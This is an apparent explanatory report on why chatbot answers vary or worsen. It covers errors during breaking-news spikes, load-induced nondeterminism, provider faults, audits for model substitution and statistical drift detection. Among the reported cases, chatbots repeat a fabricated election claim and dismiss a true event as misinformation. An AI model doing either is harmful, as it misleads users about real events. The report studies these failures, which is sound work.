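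Planted pages are deliberate attacks, unlike most of the damage described here, but rumours and honest mistakes can fill the same gap. On the day of Maduro's capture, photographs appearing to show him under armed guard spread on social media. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that some carried the watermark of Google's AI tools. The White House had confirmed the operation but had released no official pictures of Maduro in custody, so a system that searched for one would have found only fakes.

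In late October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections, a video clip, probably altered with AI, contained a fabricated allegation against a Senate candidate. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the claim when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, asked about it. By the time AFP ran its own test, fact-checkers had widely debunked the story, and the tools cited the fact-checks.

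Microsoft said there had been "limited reliable information available" at the time of the first test. Both this explanation and the change in the answers fit the idea of a void that later fills. But the explanation is also convenient for the company, and a system that finds only one doubtful source could still report that the claim is unconfirmed.

### False premises and surprising truths

People who have half-heard a story often include mistakes in their questions. The false-premise test by Suzgun and colleagues imitated this by changing one detail of a real event. One question asked what percentage of a policy plan the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article gave 53% but credited the figure to a different organisation. The correct option was therefore that there was not enough information to answer, but a chatbot that only matched the number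 would choose 53%.

The four chatbots scored between 88% and 96% on the unaltered questions and between 19% and 70% on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Detecting the false premise and answering correctly were partly separate abilities. Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected 78% of the false premises but often still picked a wrong option. Grok 4 detected fewer but answered correctly more often.

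These scores probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The test covered four days, used only English, and was designed to mislead with small changes that many people would also miss. The researchers call the results suggestive.

Chatbots did better on a later test with cruder falsehoods. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All the chatbots rejected that premise, and on average they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They also left fewer false claims unchallenged than traditional search engines did. Systems had improved since the earlier test, but the questions were also different, so comparing the two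 results doesn't measure progress.

In the Maduro case, the premise was true and two chatbots rejected it. Perplexity even suggested that the user had seen misinformation. Making a system more likely to reject startling claims therefore also makes it deny more real events, especially during a spike, when the startling claim that everyone is asking about is often true. Suppose 90 of every 100 such questions have a true premise and 10 have a false one. A system that rejects 80% of the false premises and 20% of the true ones will reject 8 false claims and 18 true ones, so more than two-thirds of its denials will be wrong.

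Refusing to answer avoids both errors but leaves people uninformed. NewsGuard found that the leading chatbots declined 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none a year later, when they could search the web. By then they repeated the false claims 35% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. If the system has searched, a fourth option is to report what is known, give the time of the latest source, and state what remains unconfirmed.

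### How long the wrong answers last

Tests during real events suggest that the worst errors last between an hour and a day. The NZ Herald reported a series of such tests from July 2024. Five hours after a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally, ChatGPT answered that there had been no assassination attempt, but its answers were correct by the next day. Immediately after Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race, ChatGPT answered that he was still running, but this was corrected within an hour. Microsoft's Copilot answered direct questions about the withdrawal correctly almost at once. These systems are long out of date, but the errors about Maduro's capture 18 months later followed a similar pattern.

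Such errors can do more harm than their duration suggests, because people ask most in the hours when the system is least reliable. Suppose half of a day's questions about an event arrive in the first four hours, when 60% of the answers are wrong, and the other half arrive later, when 5% are wrong. Over the whole day, 32.5% of the answers are wrong, but a tester who tries the system the next morning finds an error rate of 5%.

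That makes recency spikes hard to study after the fact. Reporters who tested systems within hours of an event used a handful of prompts, often once each, so their results show that a failure happened but not how often. Larger studies such as Suzgun's provide reliable averages but do not cover a spike. A good measurement would need a set of questions prepared before the event, many repetitions of each, and a record of which pages existed when the system gave each answer.

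Elections are a partial substitute, because researchers know when the questions will come. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude was wrong about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its programming interface, where some safeguards may be inactive. The researchers replied that a separate comparison with the public website gave similar results.

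Elections are scheduled and officials publish the rules well in advance, so a shortage of early sources can't explain most of these errors. Chatbots may make the same mistakes when few people are asking about elections. To attribute any of the errors to the surge of questions, researchers would need to ask the same questions before the surge began.

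## What heavy traffic does to answers

A recency spike changes what people ask, and it can also increase the number of requests a chatbot's servers must handle at once. These effects are separate, since a surge of questions about an old subject also increases the load on the servers. High volume alone can change an answer's wording, through rounding in the server's arithmetic, or delay the answer until it is useless. Some users also believe that providers switch to weaker models when demand is high, but this is much harder to establish.

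### How load changes the arithmetic

Servers process requests in groups, or batches, because a GPU can work on many at once. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that a model produced 27 times as many tokens per second in batches of 32 as with one request at a time. Batch size grows with traffic, so a request may run almost alone at a quiet hour but share the GPU with dozens of others at a busy one.

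Batch size can change the numbers a model calculates, although in principle it shouldn't, because the model calculates each answer from its own prompt. The calculation contains long sums, which the software divides into parts differently depending on the batch size. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total.

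Zhang (2025), in *Notes & Learnings*, gives an example in a 16-bit format that can store only whole numbers in the range from 1,024 to 2,048. Adding 23.4 to 1,230 gives 1,253.4, which rounds to 1,253. Adding another 23.4 gives 1,276.4, which rounds to 1,276. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,276.8, which rounds to 1,277.

Such a difference usually has no visible effect. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the highest score is normally well above the rest. But if the top two scores are almost tied, a rounding difference can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the one chosen, so the rest of the answer may also change. This can happen even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

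Bigger batches don't necessarily cause bigger changes. In one of Verma's tests, the answer to a fixed prompt changed from the 58th token onwards in a batch of 8, but not in batches of 32 or 128. The change did not appear when Verma repeated the test with the same model.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 blog post, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed these differences mainly to changes in load, which change the batch size. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel processors finish their work, but a typical run of a language model contains no additions whose order depends on which processor finishes first. According to a summary of the post, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, while all 1,000 runs with batch-invariant software gave the same answer.

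A batch-invariant server adds up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how the serving program SGLang does this. SGLang cuts long sums into pieces of a fixed size, whereas a standard server chooses the size to suit the batch. It also divides long prompts only at multiples of 2,048 tokens. Suppose two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together and the server can read 8,192 tokens per round. A standard server fills the first round with 2,192 tokens of the second prompt, so the cut depends on the length of the first. The batch-invariant version reads 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the other 144 places empty.

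In 50 trials, the standard server produced up to 18 different outputs, while the batch-invariant one always produced a single output. The batch-invariant mode was 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version.

### Different answers or worse ones

In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether load makes answers worse as well as different. They gave two models the 1,319 school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, using a standard server at temperature zero. They kept 8 problems in progress at a time, then 64, and finally sent all 1,319 at once, which overloaded the server.

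| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 8 at a time | 93.71% | 94.69% |
| Accuracy, 64 at a time | 93.93% | 94.92% |
| Accuracy, all at once | 94.01% | 94.62% |
| Problems on which the text changed | 790 | 484 |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |

The load changed the text of most of Qwen's solutions but only 2.5% of its final answers, and the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Qwen solved four more problems when the server was overloaded than under the lightest load, and Llama solved one fewer.

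This is good evidence that rounding does not noticeably lower average accuracy on problems like these. But it comes from a single benchmark, which has short solutions and is easy for these models. Rounding has more chances to change a step when an agent writes many thousands of tokens, and the agent may not be able to undo a wrong action. Each score also has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so the test could have missed a small effect.

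Average accuracy can also stay stable while some users get worse answers. Verma compared answers with and without prefix caching, which saves time by reusing earlier calculations when prompts begin with the same text. Turning it on changed the answer text on 34% to 47% of problems in three models, but average accuracy moved by less than a point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of problems went from right to wrong, and a similar or larger number went from wrong to right.

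Removing the variation slows generation. The deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as their standard settings. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. It keeps the fast calculation routines and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which routine is chosen.

Operators have to tune Detent for the traffic they expect. In the worst case measured, settings tuned for another kind of traffic made responses take 4.17 times as long as the right settings did. A surge that changes the typical length of requests could therefore slow the server when it is busiest.

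Batch size can affect answers far more through a software bug than through rounding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug in which a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

### Answers that arrive too late

Some systems can't wait for a slow answer. An automated laboratory may have to stop a reaction after 35 seconds, and if the model has not answered by then, the software carries out a preset action called a fallback. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, studied this using simulated decisions about laboratory samples, where the fallback was to reject the sample.

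One experiment measured the effect of load by running Qwen3-8B on one GPU with a 45-second deadline. The model answered directly in fast mode, using about seven tokens, but wrote out its reasoning first in thinking mode, averaging about 1,400 tokens per answer. Requests arrived in simultaneous bursts of either 8 or 56, six of which were scored in each burst.

| | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
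| Thinking answers on time | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| Average arrival of thinking answers | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Fast answers on time | 100% | 100% |
| Average arrival of fast answers | 2.6 s | 14.2 s |

Thinking answers took 48 seconds longer under the heavier load, and 40 of those seconds passed while the server was writing the answer. Its speed on each answer had fallen from 35.8 to 17.4 tokens per second. The longest answer that can arrive on time is roughly

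speed × (deadline − time to first token).

With 8 requests, the first token appeared after 2.1 seconds, which left 42.9 seconds at 35.8 tokens per second, enough for about 1,500 tokens. With 56 requests, it appeared after 10 seconds, which left 35 seconds at 17.4 tokens per second, enough for about 600. Half of the thinking answers at that load were longer than 1,260 tokens. The server's total output tripled, so an operator who watched only that figure would have seen an improvement.

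Deadlines can also discard the most useful answers. In a separate test with Claude Haiku 5.5 and a deadline of 2.1 seconds, answers that used reasoning but missed the deadline improved on the fallback by about five times as much as answers that met it. Nearly all the answers that arrived on time had involved no reasoning. The test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reasoning and how much from the kinds of cases that led the model to reason.

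One remedy is to request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and use the fast one if the thinking one is late. Barazandeh and colleagues tested this rule by replaying recorded answers. At each deadline it did slightly better than whichever single mode was better, but it cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. A live test was inconclusive.

The fall from 79.2% to 1.4% is specific to a small model on one GPU that received every request at the same moment. A large provider can spread a surge over many machines, and a chatbot normally delivers its answer even when it is late, so the user sees only a delay. Time limits on one of a chatbot's components could still lower its accuracy. For example, a chatbot that stopped waiting for a slow web search would have to answer from its training data, which would lower accuracy most on questions about recent events.

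An overloaded server may also give no answer. *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports 36-hour tests under sustained heavy load, in which one set-up dropped about 15.6% of requests. That share did not grow during the test, which suggests a fixed limit on capacity.

### The claim that providers downgrade answers

Providers have a motive to serve weaker answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that large models are expensive to run and that customers want quick replies. A provider can lower its costs and reply faster by using a smaller model or a quantized one, which stores its weights less precisely. Doing so only at busy times would free capacity when it is scarcest. An external surge in traffic would then have triggered an internal change of model.

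To support the claim, a tester would have to put the same questions to the same model many times, at busy and quiet hours, and find that the busy-hour answers were worse by more than chance would produce. Even then, timeouts or bugs might explain the decline. Proving that the provider deliberately switched to a weaker model would take further evidence, such as outputs that match the weaker model's, or the provider's records.

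In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025, and averaged each set of ten scores. They report that daily and weekly rhythms account for about 20% of the variation in these averages. They suggest that server load may be the reason, but say they have no causal proof.

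Chance could account for nearly all the variation in their averages, which leaves little for such a rhythm to explain. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so chance alone would give averages of ten scores a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The variance implied by their results is about 0.0069. They also tested about 88 frequencies with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, which would produce about four false rhythms by chance. They found six, none with a 24-hour period.

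By contrast, a smaller test found little sign that heavy traffic affects answers. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports five days of runs with GPT-4.1, including a weekend. Responses were faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average results stayed relatively stable. Five days are too few to rule out a small effect.

After users complained about Claude in August 2025, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load," and blamed three bugs. Outsiders can't verify this denial, and it covers only one company's deliberate choices. One of the bugs depended on batch size, and a bug of that kind could make quality vary with load without anyone intending it.

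The dispute returned in April 2026, when Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to InfoQ (2026), the analysis covered 6,852 session files and found that the model was reasoning less before it edited code. VibeCodeHQ reports that the reasoning was shallowest at 5 pm and 7 pm Pacific time, which Laurenzo took as a sign that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load. The hourly pattern appeared only after Anthropic had begun hiding the reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that hiding it changed only the display, not how much the model could reason.

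The hourly pattern is worth investigating, but it is weak evidence of rationing because hidden reasoning is hard to measure and programmers may bring different tasks to the tool in the evening. Anthropic's later account of the tool's problems did not confirm every claim in the analysis, and Fortune (2026) quotes a user who still did not trust it.

That account did confirm one automatic cut made for speed. Claude Code discarded older reasoning from sessions that had been idle, and a bug made it do so again on every later turn, which made the model forgetful (Willison, 2026). The trigger was idle time rather than server load. Similarly, Perplexity used fewer resources on the question about Maduro because of suspected fraud.

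Companies that host openly available models sometimes serve something other than the named model. An audit by Gao and colleagues, cited in *One Token Is Enough* (2026), found that a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the published weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) monitored 53 services and found lasting changes in eight. In one case the host, Together AI, had announced that it was redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. Changes that last for days are unlikely to be responses to hourly shifts in load, and finding a deviation from the published weights doesn't reveal its cause.

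Customers can also cause a switch by using software that sends each request to whichever provider is fastest or cheapest. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He et al., 2026) estimated that such routing would raise the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% compared with using the developer's own service, but did not establish that the answers would be equally good.

None of these cases shows a provider switching to a weaker model because its servers were busy. But existing audits could easily miss such a switch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a statistical test could not detect a substitute model that answered 20% of requests. A provider that switched only at peak times might send less than that share of a day's requests to the weaker model.

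Auditors could get around this by testing busy hours separately. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* estimates that hourly checks cost about $0.52 per service a year. Auditors would still have to distinguish a substitute model from ordinary rounding differences, since answers also vary with load when a server runs the advertised model. Batch-invariant software would solve that problem for models with public weights, because anyone with the same set-up could rerun a request and check whether the outputs match exactly.

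## Declines caused by the provider or by the people judging

When a model's answers seem to get worse, the provider may have changed the model or the software around it, or the answers may be as good as before and the people judging them may have become harder to please. Both explanations need to be ruled out before anyone blames the decline on changed inputs, damaged data or breaking news.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

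When users complained about Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August and found three overlapping faults.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, it sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

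About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message misrouted. Even a low misrouting rate can affect many users, because each user sends many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of reaching the wrong server at least once. The actual requests weren't independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

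The second fault was a wrong setting on one type of server. From August 25, it occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers and obvious syntax errors could appear in code. The third fault was the bug that depended on batch size. It was in a compiler, the software that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips. A workaround for another problem had hidden the bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause.

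Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also admits it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed, average accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, chance alone typically moves the score by about one percentage point.

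Privacy rules slowed the search further. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers lacked the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, and an outsider could just as easily have blamed heavier traffic.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

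The complaints the next spring were about Claude Code in particular. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traces them to three changes, each meant to make the tool faster or less wordy.

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | The repeated deletion of old reasoning after an idle period, described earlier | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
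| April 16 to 20 | An instruction to keep final answers within 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls within 25 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The provider chose the lower default deliberately, trading quality for speed. Internal tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter delays, and users could switch back, but most kept the default. The other two losses were accidents. The deletion fault passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. The length instruction passed several weeks of testing. Engineers discovered the loss it caused only when they ran a broader set of evaluations and removed the instructions line by line.

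None of this affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model directly. A customer with access to both can therefore run the same task on each with matching settings. If only the product does worse, its own software is probably at fault.

Before Anthropic published its account, users had pointed to falling benchmark scores. According to Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers*, the researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the scores came from different sets of tasks and differed little on the tasks the sets shared. The users were right that something had changed, but the benchmark comparison was poor evidence for it.

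Both accounts come from the company itself, which has little reason to invent faults but could leave some out. Other notices give customers much less information. The first message in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from October 27, listed three affected parts of the API but gave no cause and didn't make clear whether answers were worse or only slow.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

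The best-known outside comparison, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on the same tasks. On 1,000 questions about whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters in March to four in June.

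In a test with 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed as delivered fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version added marks that format code for display, which stopped the code from running. Once the researchers removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version still solved 52%.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the paper's first version, argues that a change in a model's behaviour is not the same as a loss of ability. Fine-tuning, the further training that shapes how a model responds, can suppress an ability without removing it. The test in that first version used only prime numbers, so a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 100%. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June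 version almost always guessed "composite".

The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised paper in which half the numbers are composite, so constant guessing can't explain the March score. The critics and the revised paper probably disagree because they used different composites. The critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30, whereas the revised paper sampled from all composites. Many of those are even or end in 5, and the March version could identify them. Without the request for step-by-step reasoning, the March version scored 59.6%, so most of its lead came from writing out steps, which the June version didn't do. This supports the critics' main point, since a model that skips the steps may still be able to carry them out.

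The distinction doesn't help customers much, as the critics acknowledge, because software that depends on the old behaviour may break. Whether GPT-4 got worse at programming depends on the fixed standard used to judge it. It did much worse when its code had to run as delivered, but better when somebody cleaned up the code first.

### How customers can test a hosted model

Even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question, so a test for change has to measure that variation first. Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave an opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

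*Model Equality Testing* (2024), the method used in the audit of Llama services described earlier, compares two samples of answers to the same prompts. One comes from a trusted reference, such as a copy of the model that the tester runs, and the other comes from the hosted service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the test measures how many characters or tokens differ between answers. If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples should be about as similar as answers within one sample.

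Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a much cheaper test. It sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, together with the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. Let aᵢ be the average log-probability of token i in an earlier set of replies, bᵢ its average in a later set, and n the number of tokens. The test calculates

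S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

The test then shuffles the earlier and later replies together many times and recalculates S each time. If few shuffles produce a value as large as the original, the service has probably changed. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for equality testing, and the cheaper test was also more sensitive.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months, with a stricter threshold, and found 37 suspected changes. Thirty-four involved models with public weights, where customers might expect the most stability. None occurred in the 19 OpenAI services. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details of earlier suspected changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

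Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on one large marketplace supply log-probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by an overlapping group, needs only the output. Its method searches for prompts on which the top two tokens are almost tied, so that the reply varies even at temperature zero. A small change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. The method sends five such prompts three times each. If the two tokens were still equally likely on every prompt, three replies to one prompt would agree with probability 1/4, and the replies would agree on all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

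These tests detect changes whether or not they make the model worse. A new chip, a harmless software update or an improvement can trigger them. A pass is also limited evidence. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied equality testing to unofficial services claiming to offer well-known models, warns that finding no difference does not certify a service as genuine. API tests would have missed the changes to Claude Code. They would probably also have missed the routing error in early August 2025, which affected 0.8% of traffic, because 15 requests have only an 11% chance of including an affected one.

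Somebody has to score a model's answers to learn whether a change has made them worse. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adapts the way laboratories check a scale. The tester first compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then alters a model by known amounts to find the smallest shift the test can detect. If the test later finds no change, the tester knows how large a change it could have missed. On two small models, the method reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points.

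Kaplan also found that the result can depend on the reasoning setting. One model, trained on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, showed no extra misbehaviour as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Customers should therefore test with the settings they use, particularly because a provider can change the default.

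### When the judges' standards rise

Ratings can fall even if every test shows that the system is unchanged. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and see answers from two unnamed models. Visitors can pick the better answer, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The study covers 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of fixed model versions.

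For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The ranking of the models was much steadier. Among the 2024 votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won 66.5% of the time, with no trend.

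The researchers checked whether something other than the voters' standards could explain the rise:

| Possible explanation | Check | Monthly rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | Adjust for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty tags | 1.63 |
| Different prompts | Use only easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions | 1.41 |
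| Changes in how companies ran the models | Use only models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with their own earlier votes | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compare the same voter's votes on the same pair | 2.30 |

Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each later month. That fits the idea that people's standards rise as they get used to better AI, including AI they use elsewhere.

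None of the checks isolates questions about recent events. The fixed models' knowledge was becoming outdated, which would make both answers worse without necessarily changing which was better. This external cause may explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. By August 2024, the share for the same pairs was 17.8 points higher than in May 2023. Outdated knowledge could explain all of that rise only if it made the answers bad for at least 17.8% of prompts, which seems too many given how few of Perplexity's searches concerned current events that summer.

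The study's data also lack prompt text and identify voters by network address, which several people may share. They don't show whether voters had higher standards or read more closely. They end on August 14, 2024, so they don't show whether standards have kept rising since. Nor do they show whether people who don't visit such a website became pickier at the same rate.

### Fixed prompts and fixed answers

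Of the 18 fixed models with the most votes, 17 appeared to be getting worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu subtracted the monthly changes seen in other models' pairs, the average fell to 0.19. They suggest that saved pairs of prompts and answers would be an even stricter reference, because they also hold the task fixed.

An operator can combine this with a rerun of the system. It saves a set of prompts, the system's answers and the share of those answers that judges accept. Later it runs the same prompts again and has current judges rate the old and new answers together, without telling them which are which. The change in the acceptance rate then splits in two:

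new answers now − old answers then = (new answers now − old answers now) + (old answers now − old answers then).

The first bracket is the change in the system and the second is the change in the judges. Suppose judges accepted 80% of the answers in January. In June they accept 65% of the new answers and 72% of the January answers. Of the 15 points lost, 7 come from the system (72 − 65) and 8 from the judges (80 − 72).

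| New answers compared with old ones, both judged now | Old answers compared with their original rating | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As good | As high | Neither the system nor the judges have changed on these prompts |
| Worse | As high | The system has changed |
| As good | Lower | The judges' standards have risen |
| Worse | Lower | Both have changed |
| Better | Lower | The system has improved, but rising standards hide some or all of the gain |

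The prompts need stable correct answers. An old reply naming Nicolás Maduro as Venezuela's president would now get a lower rating even if the judges' standards had stayed the same, because the facts have changed. If the system searches the web, the rerun should use saved copies of the original pages, or a change in those pages will look like a change in the system. The prompts should also go through the same product and settings that users have. They should include long sessions with breaks, since single questions would have missed the deletion fault in Claude Code.

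The same method works when a language model does the judging. Its provider may update it too, but rescoring the old answers shows how far its standard has moved. Small faults remain hard to detect. With 500 prompts and an acceptance rate of 80%, chance typically moves each rate by about 1.8 points, more than the 2025 routing error could have caused in its first weeks.

If the new answers are as good as the old ones and the old ones keep their rating, but users' complaints are still rising, the most likely cause is an external one. The saved prompts can't reveal it because they don't include what is new in the questions and data now reaching the system.

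## Detecting that the data have changed

An operator can detect changes in a system's inputs by comparing recent inputs with earlier ones. This comparison needs no labels, so it can start weeks before outcomes arrive, and most drift alarms depend on it.

### Two samples and two kinds of error

Dolin and colleagues treat the comparison as a two-sample test. The null hypothesis is that the reference batch and the evaluation batch come from the same distribution. The analyst calculates a statistic T, which measures how different the two batches look, and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold c.

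A false alarm occurs when T exceeds c although the distribution has not changed, and a miss occurs when the distribution has changed but T stays below c. The analyst chooses c to fix the rate of false alarms, often at 5%. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real change, then depends on the size of the change and the amount of data.

If a test on a small batch of data raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose 20% of a music service's subscribers used to be inactive, and an analyst checks 500 recent subscribers. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm if the inactive share in the sample differs from 20% by more than 3.5 percentage points. If the true share has risen to 22%, the test detects the rise only about 21% of the time. With 5,000 subscribers, the threshold falls to 1.1 points and the test detects the same rise about 94% of the time.

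*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to set the threshold c by simulation. The analyst draws many artificial samples from the old distribution, calculates T for each, and sets c at the value that only 5% of the T values exceed.

### Four ways to measure a difference

Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people a credit model was built on. Let pᵢ be the old share of category i and qᵢ its new share. Then

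PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

If easy inputs fall from 80% to 50% of the total and hard ones rise from 20% to 50%, the index is (−0.3) × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.141 + 0.275, or about 0.42. For a numeric variable such as age, the analyst first groups the values into bins, typically ten.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on values that have an order. Let F(x) be the share of a batch with values of x or less. The statistic is the largest gap between the two batches:

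D = max |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

A kernel two-sample test compares whole records. A kernel is a function k that gives a high score to two similar records and a low score to two different ones. The usual statistic, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If both batches come from the same distribution, records are as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero.

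The last method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each batch and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, its accuracy should be close to 50%, the same as guessing. An accuracy of 54% on 1,000 test records would be strong evidence of a change, because guessing would score that high less than 1% of the time.

The table shows all four applied to the change from 80/20 to 50/50. The kernel used here equals 1 for two inputs of the same kind and 0 otherwise.

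| Method | Result for 80/20 to 50/50 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.42 | Changes within a bin, and changes in how columns relate |
| KS test | D = 0.30 | Changes in how columns relate, and small changes among extreme values |
| Kernel test | MMD² = 0.18 | Changes that the chosen kernel hardly registers |
| Classifier | 65% accuracy at best | Changes too subtle to learn from the records available |

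Suppose half of a service's subscribers are young and half have a student discount. At first only the young subscribers have the discount, and later only the older ones do. The proportions within the age and discount columns haven't changed, so PSI and the KS statistic are zero for both. A kernel test, or a classifier trained to tell old records from new ones, can detect the change because it uses the columns together. But a classifier may also tell the records apart by something trivial, such as an account number that always rises.

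Rare categories are a problem for PSI. A category that grows from 0.1% to 5% adds 0.19 to the index by itself, and one present in only one batch makes the index infinite. Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite in that case because it compares each batch with the average of the two. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that it cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. The KS test makes little sense for categories with no natural order, such as the way a customer applied for a loan.

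### Where the 0.1 and 0.25 cutoffs come from

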